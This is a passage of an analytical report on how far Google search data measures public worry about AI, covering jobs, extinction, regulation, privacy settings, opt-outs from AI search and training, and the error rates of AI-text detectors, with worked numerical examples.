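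Searches for other illnesses can be just as misleading. *Is Google Trends a reliable tool for digital epidemiology?* compared searches for six conditions with medical records of how common they were, and found no correlation. Some of the conditions, such as nosebleeds, got little press, while others, such as Ebola, had been covered heavily by the Italian media.

Healthy people who looked up flu symptoms out of fear were a source of error in Google's flu estimates, but they are the people that researchers studying worry would want to count.

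The drift does apply to an index of worry about AI based on searches. Google has changed its search engine a great deal since 2013, most recently by adding AI-written answers. The drift would also be harder to notice. Google could compare its flu estimates with new CDC figures every week, but nobody publishes a weekly count of people worried about AI, so the index could be wrong by a factor of two for years before anyone found out.

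The flu researchers did find Google's search-based estimates useful when combined with the older CDC data. The average error of the combined estimates was about half that of Google's estimates alone and a quarter lower than that of the CDC data alone. Searches about AI may likewise be most useful alongside surveys, to fill the months between them.

### An AI attention index with three checkpoints

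*Coupled-NeuralHP* (Rafe and Das, 2026) compared an index of AI searches with a survey, but at only three points in time. Its main aim was to forecast AI patents and public interest in AI together. To measure public interest, Rafe and Das took monthly US search scores for 20 terms from January 2014 to December 2023 and put them on a common scale. They then combined the terms into an index using principal component analysis, which weights the terms to capture as much of their variation as possible. The index accounts for 58.8% of that variation.

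Rafe and Das then compared the index with the share of Americans who told Pew that they had heard "a lot" about AI. The correlation was 0.57, but it means almost nothing because it is based on only three data points.

Suppose, for example, that 20%, 25% and 30% of people say in three successive surveys that they have heard a lot about AI, and that the index stands at 30, 65 and 50 on the same dates. The correlation is 0.57. The three index scores can be arranged in six orders, and two of them (30, 65, 50 and 30, 50, 65) give a correlation of 0.57 or higher, so shuffling the scores at random would produce a correlation at least that high one time in three.

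The standard significance test leads to the same conclusion. If the index and the survey were unrelated, three points would still give a correlation at least this far from zero, positive or negative, about 61% of the time. To pass the usual 5% threshold, the correlation would have to be above 0.997, with the points almost on a straight line. The result doesn't count against the index either, since the true relationship could be strong and three points would be too few to show it.

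The index would not measure worry even if more surveys settled whether it follows how much people have heard about AI. Many of its terms, such as "neural network" and "computer vision", are ones a student or programmer would look up. Only about five are close to a public concern: "deepfake", "AI ethics", "AI bias", "AI regulation" and "AI surveillance". None mentions jobs or human extinction. The analysis also produced a second mix of terms that picked out a later surge in searches about generative AI and its governance, but the index uses only the first mix. Rafe and Das acknowledge that Google Trends captures attention rather than attitudes, and present the Pew comparison as a descriptive check.

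### Worries that never become searches

People search when they can put a problem into words and think an answer would help. Fear of deportation meets both conditions. *Using Google Trends to Measure Issue Salience for Hard-to-Survey Populations* reports that immigrants' anxiety about deportation, as measured by searches, rose in response to policy threats such as Arizona's 2010 immigration law. Lawyers and reporters may have made some of those searches, but immigrants who feared deportation had urgent reasons to look up the rules and perhaps good reason to avoid pollsters.

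It seems likely that p is much lower for loss of control of AI than for job loss, though there is little direct evidence about either. Someone may feel uneasy about machines that nobody can stop but not know that researchers have a name for this. Even people who know the name have little reason to look it up, because there is no form to fill in or setting to change. By contrast, a person who fears losing a job can search for training courses or find out which occupations are most at risk. A survey that asked people both what worries them about AI and what they have searched for would help to estimate p.

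Mellon also points out that however many people search for Donald Trump, the vast majority do not, and the search data contain no information about what they think of him. Search data likewise can't show what people think about AI if they have never typed a question about it.

The difference in p could be large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose a million people worry about losing their jobs to AI, and one in 100 of them searches for it once in a given month. That makes 10,000 searches, and curious people add 5,000. Suppose also that two million worry about loss of control, but only one in 2,000 of them searches for it once that month. That makes 1,000 searches, and students and journalists add 2,000. Job loss would get 15,000 searches and loss of control 3,000, although twice as many people worry about loss of control.

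## Which worries about AI appear in search data?

Studies of AI searches have found worries about jobs, danger, scams, unreliable answers, privacy, regulation and children, but they differ on which ranks first. Most of the studies come from marketing firms or software companies, and each uses its own list of search phrases and its own way of combining them, which can determine the ranking.

### Early attempts

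*Views of AI, robots, and automation based on internet search data* (2018), from the American think tank Brookings, compared a year of weekly Google Trends scores for the United States with the news. Searches about robots peaked in January 2018, during a consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. Searches about automation peaked when Tesla announced a partly self-driving lorry. Searches about privacy were steady until news broke in March 2018 that the data firm Cambridge Analytica had taken Facebook users' data without their consent.

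Explaining peaks in AI searches after the fact is risky, because there is some AI news nearly every week. Brookings matched one of the highest peaks to the European Union's plan for a research hub, which seems unlikely to have prompted many Americans to search. In its ranking of cities by interest in AI, Monroe, Louisiana, scored 100 and San Francisco scored 46, which looks more like noise from a small sample than a real difference. Brookings warned that searches measure interest in a subject, not whether people feel good or bad about it.

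Five years later, the website Blocles4u ignored that distinction and gave countries a "fear score". It examined more than 1,000 phrases in Google's Keyword Planner, according to the Washington Examiner's *Study: US most afraid of AI, according to Google searches* (2023). It counted searches containing phrases such as "will AI", "how AI", "can AI" and "AI risk", and also considered how fast they had grown over three months. The United States scored highest, at 363, followed by India, the United Kingdom and the Philippines.

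Most of that wording doesn't necessarily express fear. "How AI" matches "how AI works", and "can AI" matches "can AI write a wedding speech". The phrases in the article are all English, which may help explain why countries where many people search in English ranked highest. The score was probably closer to a count of English-language questions about AI than a measure of fear.

### Regulation first or jobs first?

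Two more recent studies reached opposite results about jobs. In one, Cybernews, an online news outlet, and nexos.ai, which sells an AI platform to businesses, analysed American Google Trends data from 1 January to 31 October 2025. They sorted the search phrases into five categories. "Control and regulation" had the highest average score, at 27, and "data and privacy" had 26, according to Digital Journal's *The enterprise trust gap*. Jobs came last, behind misinformation and bias.

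In Vendo Digital's sponsored analysis, published in January 2026, jobs ranked first among worries about AI in UK searches. Regulation, ethics and data protection were among the smaller themes.

The search phrases don't support Digital Journal's claim that Americans worry more about losing control of AI than about losing their jobs. Digital Journal explained the result partly by a fear of AI systems evolving beyond human management, but the leading phrases in the category included "is AI legal" and "AI regulations", according to Allwork.Space's *AI Anxiety Surges In U.S. Workforce, Privacy Concerns Dominate* (2025). A shop owner might type either before using an AI-generated logo, and neither has much to do with loss of control as safety researchers use the term. The result is convenient for nexos.ai, which sells a platform that a company might buy if it worried about controlling its employees'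 use of AI.

The scoring may also have understated how much people search about jobs. Mulcrone's *Why Is Anxiety About AI Tools Outpacing Enthusiasm?* quotes the researchers' explanation that the scores show "average relative search interest rather than raw volume". If they scaled each phrase to its own peak, a high average would mostly mean that searches were steady. A phrase searched 1,000 times a week for 42 weeks and 4,000 times in the 43rd would score 25 in every week but the last, for an average of 27. A phrase searched just 100 times every week would average 100.

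PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reports that searches in the jobs category rose 233% in the week of 19 October, late in the period, and that the study linked this rise to job cuts at Amazon. If the categories were scaled separately, a rise like that would lower the jobs scores for all the earlier weeks, so jobs could have come last partly because interest in them had just jumped.

The figures for the top categories may also be unreliable. Mulcrone reports that searches about regulation and privacy rose by 256% between the weeks of 25 May and 22 June, and that regulation led until about August. Cybernews attributed the rise to political events, including a new Texas law on AI. But it happened at about the same time as the unexplained jump in searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety", which began on 5 June and ended on 2 August. If a fault at Google or automated searching caused that jump, it may have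 inflated these two categories as well.

Vendo Digital used keyword volumes over 12 months, which suit this comparison better than separately scaled scores. But the firm published almost none of its figures, and it had a publicity interest in the study, which got the firm and its head of search marketing into a national newspaper.

The firms also defined the jobs category differently. Vendo Digital included questions about whether AI could replace particular workers, such as accountants, lawyers and teachers. The job phrases Allwork.Space gives for the Cybernews study are general, "AI job loss" and "AI taking jobs".

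Grouping alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose that people in some country search for six phrases about AI each month:

| Phrase | Theme | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| "is AI legal" | Regulation | 600 |
| "AI regulations" | Regulation | 400 |
| "will AI take my job" | Jobs | 500 |
| "AI job losses" | Jobs | 300 |
| "will AI replace accountants" | Jobs | 200 |
| "will AI replace teachers" | Jobs | 200 |

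Three analysts use the same searches but disagree about which theme comes first. The first adds up the searches for each theme and puts jobs ahead of regulation, by 1,200 to 1,000. The second leaves out the phrases about particular occupations and puts regulation first, by 1,000 to 800. The third keeps all six phrases but takes the average for each theme, which puts regulation first by 500 to 300.

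The two real studies therefore don't show that Americans worry about regulation while the British worry about jobs. Vendo Digital's answer to which worry people search for most seems more plausible, but nobody can check it without the numbers.

### Looking for a job that AI can't do

Some job searches are fairly clear signs of worry. Few people would look up "AI-proof jobs" unless they thought AI might threaten their current job or the one they were training for. *Record Surge in Searches for 'AI-Proof Jobs'* (Urdiales Antelo, 2025) reported in early November that American searches for that phrase had reached record highs in the previous month. Cybernews' data stopped on 31 October, so a study that ran into the winter might have ranked jobs higher.

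People also search fairly directly about whether AI will replace jobs. Gigacalculator, an online calculator website, found that searches such as "will AI replace accountants" rose 60% between January and November 2025, according to FutureCIO's *Global search data reveals industries most anxious about automation*.

Other studies count much vaguer phrases. FutureCIO's *Global search data reveals professions feeling most vulnerable* reports 2,500 worldwide searches a month for "will AI replace software developers" and 271,000 for "AI artists". Many people who type "AI artists" probably want pictures or a tool that makes them. Bestever, which sells an AI advert generator, included "AI lawyer" in its study of which professions fear replacement (Shein, 2025, *Who's Most Afraid of Being Replaced by AI?*), but a tenant looking for free advice about a deposit might also type that phrase.

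Zety, a résumé company, measured anxiety about AI in its *AIxiety Across America Report* by averaging each American state's Google Trends scores for eight phrases over the year to 16 September 2025. Four phrases were about losing work, such as "AI layoffs" and "AI taking jobs". The other four included "AI course" and "AI certification", so a state could score as anxious because many people there wanted to study AI. The District of Columbia came first with 90 and Washington state second with 79, while North and South Dakota tied for last with 21. Zety suggested that Hawaii's high score of 73 partly reflected concern for its cultural identity, but none of the eight phrases is about culture.

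Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. ZeroBounce, which sells an email-checking service, ranked countries on job anxiety by combining search volumes with a measure of how positively people viewed AI. Freelance Informer's *Global study reveals AI job anxiety hotspots* lists "AI taking over" and "AI dangers" among the search terms, though neither term mentions work. The United States came first. According to menews247's *Do you know that the United States is the most AI-anxious country*, it had 440,000 searches, compared with 120,000 each for Mexico and the United Kingdom, 77,000 for Canada and 35,000 for Germany.

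The figures work out at about 1.3 searches for every 1,000 Americans and 1.9 for every 1,000 Canadians, so Americans do not lead once population is taken into account. ZeroBounce made some adjustment for population. The United Arab Emirates had 17% of Canada's searches but 92% of its anxiety score, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *U.S. Mexico, UK, 11 others fret over possible job losses to AI*.

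The published numbers are also inconsistent. Freelance Informer reports 150 searches in Spain, while menews247 reports 15,000. Both give Spain the same anxiety score, 17, so at least one of the search counts is badly wrong.

### Danger, scams, mistakes and homework

Vendo Digital's second theme was danger, which included the searches "AI risks", "dangers of AI" and "is AI dangerous". The firm's head of search marketing, Alfie Wakelin, called these queries "direct and emotive" and took them as a sign that people worry about the speed of AI and whether the right safeguards exist, but the queries alone are not enough evidence for that. ZeroBounce treated "AI dangers" as a job worry. The same search could therefore count towards fear of AI itself in one study and fear of unemployment in another.

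Searches about fraud included "AI scams", "deepfake scam" and "deepfake video" (a deepfake is a realistic fake picture, video or recording made with AI). Vendo Digital found fewer of these than searches about jobs. A search for "AI scams" is a fairly good sign of concern, or at least caution, but "deepfake video" could come from someone who wants to watch or make one. The count also misses victims who don't realise AI was involved and only look up their bank's fraud line.

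Another theme was whether AI gives correct answers, with searches such as "is AI reliable" and "can AI lie". Most people who type the second have probably just seen a chatbot give a made-up answer, though the wording resembles safety researchers' question about deceptive models.

Vendo Digital also found searches about AI and children, homework and exams, and thought they came from parents and teachers, but many may come from pupils. Google Trends' list of the top American searches beginning "best AI for" includes "best AI for math" and "best AI for writing essays". A pupil who wants AI to write an essay and a parent who worries that their child can no longer write one may both search for "AI homework".

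Neither Cybernews' categories nor Vendo Digital's themes include financial worries about AI. On 21 November 2026, "AI bubble" tied with a football match as the top trending search in South Korea, with more than 2,000 searches each, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Composite search leads US Google Trends daily counts* (2026). On the same day, Americans made more than 100,000 searches for "nasdaq composite index drop 2026" as share prices fell amid concerns about AI. A list of search phrases containing "AI" would omit these American searches. Some of these people may have been worried about AI only because their pensions were invested in it.

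### Extinction, suicide and regulation

Searches about human extinction have been rare, even after prominent warnings. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) charts worldwide Google Trends data from August 2021 to September 2025. Its lead author works at the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation.

Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Even then, search interest was very low. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on searches for the term.

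Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more. They peaked after news reports in 2023, 2024 and August 2025 linked chatbots to the deaths of, respectively, a Belgian man, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III and 16-year-old Adam Raine. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with those for "AI suicide". Trippenbach and colleagues take this as evidence that a concrete tragedy made people look up regulation when years of warnings about extinction had not.

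The timing fits, and it seems natural that parents who read about Adam Raine would want to know what the law allows. But "near zero" is relative to the surge in searches about suicide. Cybernews found that regulation was the leading American category for most of the months before August. Both results could be correct, because lawyers, students and company staff may have been searching for "AI regulation" steadily, but in numbers too small to see beside a major news story.

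Trippenbach and colleagues also found a smaller peak for "AI extinction" in August 2025, and attribute it to the suicide coverage. It isn't obvious why someone who had just read about a teenager's death would search for "AI extinction". A general rise in searches about AI, or a fault in the data, could have raised the figures for all three phrases at once. The researchers do acknowledge that search data is volatile and sensitive to media shocks.

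Someone frightened by a news item might also be more likely to search for "will AI take over" or "will AI kill us" than "AI extinction". The chart does not include such phrases, so it probably undercounts interest in catastrophic risk. ZeroBounce counted "AI taking over" as worry about jobs, so its job totals may include some searches about loss of control. Searches about extinction could still be rare after adding these, but the chart can't show how rare.

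### AI safety beside everyday questions

Safety researchers' vocabulary used to be very obscure. Stewart (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, compared worldwide searches for AI alignment with searches for other subjects. Search interest in alignment had roughly quadrupled in two years, to about the level of "colonization of the moon". Searches about AI in general were about as common as searches about birds.

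More recent American figures come from seodata.dev, a vendor that republishes keyword volumes from Google's advertising system. The figures in this table that have dates are from May and June 2026.

| Phrase | US searches a month |
|---|---|
| "what is AI" | 110,000 |
| "AI jobs" | 18,100 |
| "how does AI work" | 14,800 |
| "how to use AI" | 12,100 |
| "artificial intelligence and jobs" | 8,100 |
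| "pros and cons of artificial intelligence" | 2,400 |
| "AI safety" | 1,600 |
| "cons of AI" | 1,600 |
| "AI effects on jobs" | 1,000 |
| "impact of AI on society" | 590 |
| "AI safety research" | 140 |
| "what is AI safety" | 90 |

"AI safety" gets as many searches as "cons of AI" and more than "AI effects on jobs", but some of the searches for it probably come from businesses that want to prevent accidents. seodata.dev's *ai in safety* also lists what advertisers pay for a click, and a high price usually means that they hope to sell something. A click costs $14.72 for "AI safety" and $34.97 for "AI for workplace safety", compared with $1.35 for "how AI is affecting jobs". "AI safety research" is less ambiguous, and it gets only 140 searches a month in a country of about 340 million people.

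Search counts for everyday phrases can also mislead. In seodata.dev's *how ai is affecting jobs*, "AI effects on jobs" gets 1,000 searches a month, but "effects of AI on jobs" gets only 40. An analyst who checked only the second phrase would conclude that hardly anyone was interested. Google's merging of close variants probably explains why "how AI will affect jobs" and "how AI will impact jobs" both have 480 searches, and why six phrases in seodata.dev's *effect of ai on society* have exactly 590.

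"AI jobs" is the easiest phrase to misread. seodata.dev's *software engineer ai jobs* lists it alongside phrases such as "AI careers" and "AI engineer jobs", so most of its 18,100 monthly searches probably come from people who want to work in AI. The 8,100 monthly searches that seodata.dev reports for "artificial intelligence and jobs" could come from people looking for work or people afraid of losing it. Including both phrases in a study of job fears would add 26,200 searches a month, far more than all the clearer phrases about jobs in the table.

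Vendo Digital gave no figure for "is AI dangerous" in Britain, so its search volume can't be compared with that of "AI safety". The closest American phrases are about drawbacks and sound like homework questions. seodata.dev's *the cons of artificial intelligence* gives 2,400 searches for "pros and cons of artificial intelligence" and only 20 for "what are some disadvantages of artificial intelligence".

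People search for basic and practical questions about AI far more often than for any of these worries. "What is AI", listed in seodata.dev's *what data does artificial intelligence use*, gets nearly 70 times as many searches as "AI safety". "How to use AI", listed in seodata.dev's *how to make ai work for you*, gets about 12 times as many as "AI effects on jobs". Keyword volumes miss unusual wordings of both worries and practical questions, so this probably doesn't explain such large gaps.

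Products also dominate Google's list of the searches that grew most. Search Engine Land reports that Google's chatbot, Gemini, was the top trending search worldwide in 2025, and that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek came sixth. No worry about AI was in the worldwide top ten. In the United States, the top "best AI for" searches were about coding and writing.

Searches for practical help have kept growing. Lilach Bullock (2026), a marketer, tracked 30 AI phrases and found that searches for them rose 33.5% in a year. Together the phrases get 3.4 million American searches a month, more than 2,000 times the volume for "AI safety". She chose phrases from people who seemed ready to act, so her total doesn't measure what share of all AI searches are practical.

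Practical searches can also come from worried people. IT-Online, a South African technology site, links a 2026 rise in searches for AI skills to fears about automation.

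## What are people trying to do when they search for privacy, opt-outs, detectors and prices?

Someone who searches for "how to turn off AI in Google Search" is using an AI system and wants it to behave differently. The same is true of someone who looks up how to delete a chat or whether an essay will pass an AI detector (a tool that estimates whether AI made a text, image or recording). None of these searches contains a word like "danger" or "risk", so a study that looked for such words would miss them. The searches may show that people want control over AI systems they have to live with, or they may be ordinary product support, like looking up how to stop a phone from vibrating. One way to tell is to look at which of these things people can get, and what they do when they can't.

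### Where does the chat go?

Someone who types "is ChatGPT private" may want to know whether the company stores the chat, whether an employee might read it, or whether the company will train its next model on it. These questions can have different answers and involve different settings.

In late 2025 the settings of the three best-known chatbots all favoured training on users' chats. OpenAI trained on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turned off a switch named "Improve the model for everyone", which was easy to miss for someone looking for the word "privacy". Anthropic had not previously trained Claude on most consumer chats, but in August 2025 it asked users to choose whether to allow this, with the switch already set to allow it. If they accepted, Anthropic could keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. Google used Gemini chats to improve its products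 while the user's activity setting was on, which was the default for adults. Business accounts generally had stricter terms, so a person's work and personal chats could be treated differently.

Deleting a chat doesn't always remove every copy. Google let human reviewers read a sample of Gemini chats and kept those for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even if the user deleted their history. OpenAI said it erased deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties. In May 2025, the court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have erased, and that duty lasted until late September. During those months, someone with an ordinary account who looked up how to delete a chat and followed the instructions correctly could still leave a copy on OpenAI's servers.

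People can usually keep future chats out of training in a minute or two once they find the setting, but taking back something they have already typed is harder.

Some companies offer privacy as an alternative. DuckDuckGo, an American search engine that markets itself on privacy, runs a free service called Duck.ai that passes questions to other companies' models. According to Slashdot's *DuckDuckGo Installs Up 30% After Google Announced AI Search* (2026), the service first removes the user's IP address (the number that identifies their internet connection), deletes conversations within 30 days and bars their use for training. Removing the address hides where a question came from, but the company running the model still receives everything the user types, including any names or diagnoses.

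The search data on privacy is poor. The Cybernews scores don't show how many people searched, and keyword volumes are separate for each wording, so searches about the same concern are split among phrases such as "delete ChatGPT history" and "does Gemini save my chats".

### Turning off AI in Google Search

An opt-out can let someone refuse an AI feature or stop a company from training AI on their data. Publishers also want a way to keep their articles out of AI answers. These opt-outs are largely separate. If a cookery site withdraws its recipes from Google's AI Overviews, its readers will still see summaries built from other sites' recipes.

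Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 and confirmed that users could not turn them off. 9to5Google addressed its guide to readers who had searched for "how to turn off AI in Google Search", and told them there was "some bad news". Google classed the summaries as a feature of the search engine, like the fact boxes it had shown for years. Search Labs, where people can try experimental features, had a switch marked "AI Overviews and more", but Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says that turning off the experiment "will not disable all AI Overviews".

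The summaries have since become much harder to avoid. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* reports that they appeared on almost half of Google searches by September 2026, up from between 13% and 20% a year earlier. Search Engine Journal's *Why Users Are Fleeing To AI-Free Search* (2026) cites a Microsoft estimate that only 17.8% of the world's working-age population has chosen to use AI regularly. The two figures cover different populations, but many people probably see AI-written answers mainly because they use Google.

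Google's AI search still had no full off switch in October 2026, when *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search* (Corbett, 2026) described the workarounds. The simplest is to add "-ai" to the end of a search. This removes the AI summary, but it also leaves out results containing the word "ai", so it doesn't suit people searching for information about AI. It also has to be typed every time. Google also has a "Web" filter that shows only links. Chrome users can make it the default by adding a custom search engine with the code "udm=14" in its address. Corbett did this and lost the boxes of news stories and Wikipedia facts, and could no longer do sums in the search bar.

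Other search engines vary a lot. The table is based on PPC Land's *You can't turn off AI search* (2026), a June survey of ten search engines. Google's drawbacks come from Corbett.

| Search engine | How to avoid AI summaries | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Google | "Web" filter, or "-ai" after each search | No permanent setting; the filter also removes useful boxes |
| Bing | Browser extension, or "-ai" after each search | The extension also makes Bing the default search engine |
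| Yahoo | Use the tabs for images, news and so on | No control of its own |
| DuckDuckGo | Settings menu, or a separate page with AI off | Relies mainly on results from others, including Bing |
| Brave | A code added to the search address | Does not remove its separate AI chat |
| Ecosia | A setting called "Overviews" | Appears only in some regions |
| Qwant | Stay signed out | None noted |
| Startpage | Nothing to turn off | None noted |
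| Kagi | Settings | Unlimited searches start at $10 a month |
| Perplexity | Not possible | Every answer is AI-generated |

Microsoft removed a switch from Bing's settings during 2025. The extension that replaced it had six users the day after Microsoft announced it, which was too early to judge demand. People annoyed with Google also may not want Bing as their default in exchange.

This limits what search counts can show. Someone who sets up the Web filter once has no reason to search for an off switch again, while someone who can't find a setting may search several times. A high volume for "turn off AI" could therefore reflect a badly designed menu as much as strong feeling. Google Trends may also not count searches ending in "-ai", because of the hyphen, even though the people making them are trying to avoid AI.

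### The move to DuckDuckGo

Switching from Google to an AI-free search engine is clearer evidence, because it takes more effort than typing a question. On 19 May 2026, Google announced a redesigned search box with AI suggestions, follow-up questions and closer links to users' Gmail and photos. Tom's Guide's *Google is force-feeding AI with no way to opt* (2026) says DuckDuckGo then reported that American installs of its app from 20 to 25 May were 18.1% higher on average than a week earlier, and 33% higher on iPhones and iPads. CyberInsider's *DuckDuckGo sees 30% growth spike as Google forces AI on search* (2026) says the comparison was with the previous six days.

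These are DuckDuckGo's own figures, and it had an incentive to publicise them. But PPC Land reports that Apptopia, an independent app analytics firm, found a 29% increase in average daily American downloads after the announcement. DuckDuckGo also said that its growth in the United States was several times its growth elsewhere, which fits a reaction to an announcement aimed mainly at Americans. The highest daily figure is less convincing because it came on 25 May, Memorial Day, and people may install more apps on a public holiday.

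Visits to DuckDuckGo's "No AI" page, where all AI features are off by default, are better evidence that people want to avoid AI than installs are, since DuckDuckGo's ordinary search has AI features too. These visits rose by an average of 22.7% over the same six days. By 28 May they had more than tripled, and they had averaged about 84% above normal since 19 May, according to MacRumors' *DuckDuckGo's 'No AI' Search Traffic Climbs as Users Reject Google's AI Overhaul* (2026).

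The two averages together show when the big jump came. Suppose that visits were 84% above normal on average over the nine days from 20 to 28 May, and 22.7% above normal over the first six:

(9 × 84 − 6 × 22.7) / 3 ≈ 207

Visits on the last three days must then have averaged about 207% above normal, or roughly triple the usual number, if both averages use a similar baseline. The first of those days was 26 May, when TechCrunch published DuckDuckGo's figures for the surge. So most of the growth came after news stories had publicised the page, and some visitors were perhaps just curious. The smaller rise of 22.7% is a better estimate of how people responded to Google's announcement. The later visits are still some evidence of interest in AI-free search, since most of those visitors chose to open a page whose one selling point is the absence of AI.

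Google's AI Overview recommended DuckDuckGo's AI-free page to people who searched for phrases such as "no AI", according to Bonggolto (2026), in *Google Search is sending users to DuckDuckGo to avoid AI search results*. The evidence is a screenshot that DuckDuckGo posted, so it's unclear how many people saw the recommendation.

The numbers are small next to Google's. DuckDuckGo has only about 2% of the American search market, according to *DuckDuckGo installs are up 30%*, and Mohan reported on the day of the announcement that Google's searches were at an all-time high. Most people who dislike AI Overviews presumably scroll past them. According to Slashdot, Google defended itself by saying, correctly, that AI Mode is not the default, but AI Overviews appear in ordinary results and can't be turned off.

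### Schools and publishers

Even schools, which have more bargaining power than a single user, found in November 2026 that they couldn't get an AI-free Google. *DuckDuckGo пропонує свої послуги школам на тлі негативної реакції домінування штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Google told schools they could disable its chatbot, Gemini, but would lose Google Search if they turned off its other AI features. DuckDuckGo promptly offered to replace Google Search.

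*It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called the policy "extortion" and that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, objected to a company dictating how schools teach. Google said it was giving schools "more choice, not less", and that its AI features would guide pupils through problems step by step instead of handing them answers. This could help a pupil stuck on fractions, but it doesn't help a school that wants pupils to read the sources for themselves, which an off switch would allow.

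An academic writing in CNA's *I don't want AI in my online search* (2026) says it is technically possible to disable AI-generated answers, and Google's Web filter already removes them.

Publishers have done better because a regulator intervened. In June 2025 a group of independent publishers complained to the European Commission and to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority that they could not keep their work out of AI Overviews without losing their place in search results. They had money at stake. PPC Land cites research by Ahrefs, a search-marketing firm, which found that the top search result got 58% fewer clicks when an AI Overview was present. (This is a correlation, and the kinds of question that trigger a summary may attract fewer clicks anyway.)

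A year later, under pressure from the British regulator, Google added a switch that lets website owners opt out of its AI search features. It became available to British sites on 3 June 2026, with other countries due later in the year. Search Atlas (2026) says that using it does not affect a site's ranking. But Southern (2026) reports in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* that by August Google was putting Top Stories, its selection of news links, inside AI Overviews. A newspaper that opts out might therefore lose some of its most visible links.

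### Refusing to be training data

People who want to stop a company training AI on their posts often find out about the training late. In September 2024, for example, American members of LinkedIn, the professional networking site, discovered a setting, already on, that let the company use their data to train AI that generates text. LinkedIn extended this to Britain, the European Union and several other places on 3 November 2025, again with the setting on by default. The data included profiles and public posts but not private messages.

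A hypothetical LinkedIn member, Tom, reads about the change two months after it takes effect. He searches for "LinkedIn AI training opt out", finds the setting and turns it off within a few minutes. This stops LinkedIn from using his data for future training, but doesn't undo any training that has already happened. Tom would call the search a complete success, and a user satisfaction survey would record it as one, but he had wanted LinkedIn to ask him before using his data.

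Searches for how to opt out of AI training are likely to come in short bursts. A company announces a date, people share instructions, and searches fall once the date has passed. A low search figure in an ordinary month would be weak evidence of whether people mind their data being used for training.

### Who is using AI detectors?

Detectors attract far more searches than most of the worries in the public debate about AI. seodata.dev's *is grammarly accurate for ai detection* gives these American keyword volumes, last updated in June 2026:

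| Phrase | US searches a month |
|---|---|
| "grammarly ai check" | 74,000 |
| "grammarly ai detector" | 27,100 |
| "ai detector grammarly" | 9,900 |
| "is grammarly ai detector accurate" | 1,000 |
| "is grammarly ai checker accurate" | 590 |
| "how accurate is grammarly ai detection" | 390 |
| "does grammarly ai detector work" | 70 |

"Grammarly ai check" alone gets about 46 times as many searches as "AI safety" and 74 times as many as the most common question about the tool's accuracy. Some people may check accuracy in other ways, but most seem to want a result without asking how far to trust it.

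Grammarly is a writing assistant, so many of these searches probably come from people checking their own work. A student might check an essay she wrote herself because she fears her lecturer's software will flag it. Another might type the same search to find out whether her use of a chatbot shows. Office workers and job applicants presumably do the same with reports and cover letters.

Search data is less useful for understanding teachers. Many use detectors built into the software their students use to submit work, so they never need to search for one. This may be part of why Turnitin, which sells to schools and universities, gets fewer visits from search than GPTZero, a detector anyone can open in a browser. AirOps' *GPTZero Organic Growth Opportunities* estimates that search brings Turnitin about 700,000 visits a month and GPTZero about 1.85 million. It also estimates that about 29% of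 GPTZero's search visits come from searches for "ai detector" and 16% from searches for "ai checker". AirOps was pitching its marketing services to GPTZero at the time.

*Scribbr AI Detector*, a page of traffic estimates for a detector aimed at students, shows visits falling from 1.90 million in March to about 700,000 in July. Summer holidays probably explain part of the fall, but visits had already dropped to 1.09 million in April, when many students have essays due. The tool may also have been losing users to competitors, and one year of data isn't enough to separate the two effects.

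Voice detectors get much less use. *AI Voice Detector*, from the same source, shows about 15,000 to 59,000 visits a month for one such tool. People can worry about cloned voices without using a detector, so low traffic doesn't imply low concern. In the earlier invented example, Marta's mother could not have uploaded the call to a website while the stranger with her grandson's voice was asking her for money. Her best protection was to hang up and ring her grandson, which required no search.

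Some people would rather hide AI images than test them one by one. In 2025, DuckDuckGo added a filter that removes AI-generated images from search results. Tom's Guide quotes DuckDuckGo's communications chief calling the filter one of the most popular search features the company has launched in years.

### How often are detectors wrong?

Detectors have improved, but their error rates depend heavily on the tool and the writer. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. It had caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. That year Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-generated, though they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. This is probably because the detectors flagged predictable wording,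 and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary.

Newer commercial detectors do better. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the best one they tested wrongly flagged almost none of the longer human-written passages, while an open-source detector flagged a large share of them. Turnitin says its detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human-written documents. A student who searches for "ai detector" doesn't know which kind of tool will come up, and the university's detector may still flag work that another one passed.

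Even a rate of 1% can produce many false accusations, because most essays may be honest. The share of flagged essays that are really human-written is:

false share = f × (1 − b) / [f × (1 − b) + d × b]

Here b is the share of essays that AI wrote, d is the share of those that the detector flags, and f is the share of human-written essays it wrongly flags.

Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, AI wrote 10% of them, and a detector catches 80% of the AI essays but wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. It flags 800 of the 1,000 AI essays and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so about one in ten flagged students is innocent. If AI wrote only 2% of the essays, the detector flags 160 AI essays and 98 human ones, and 38% of flagged students are innocent. If AI wrote 10% but the detector wrongly flags 5% of human essays, it flags 800 AI essays and 450 human ones, and 36% of flagged students are innocent.

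The risk also builds up for each student. An honest student who hands in 30 essays during a degree, with a 1% chance of a false flag each time, has about a 26% chance of at least one. That assumes the errors are independent, which is probably wrong, since a detector may repeatedly flag the same person's style. Some honest students therefore face almost no risk and others face a lot. It is reasonable for even an honest student to check an essay with a detector before handing it in. But the student wants evidence that they wrote the essay, which a detector can't provide and saved drafts would be better for.

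### What does AI cost, and who pays?

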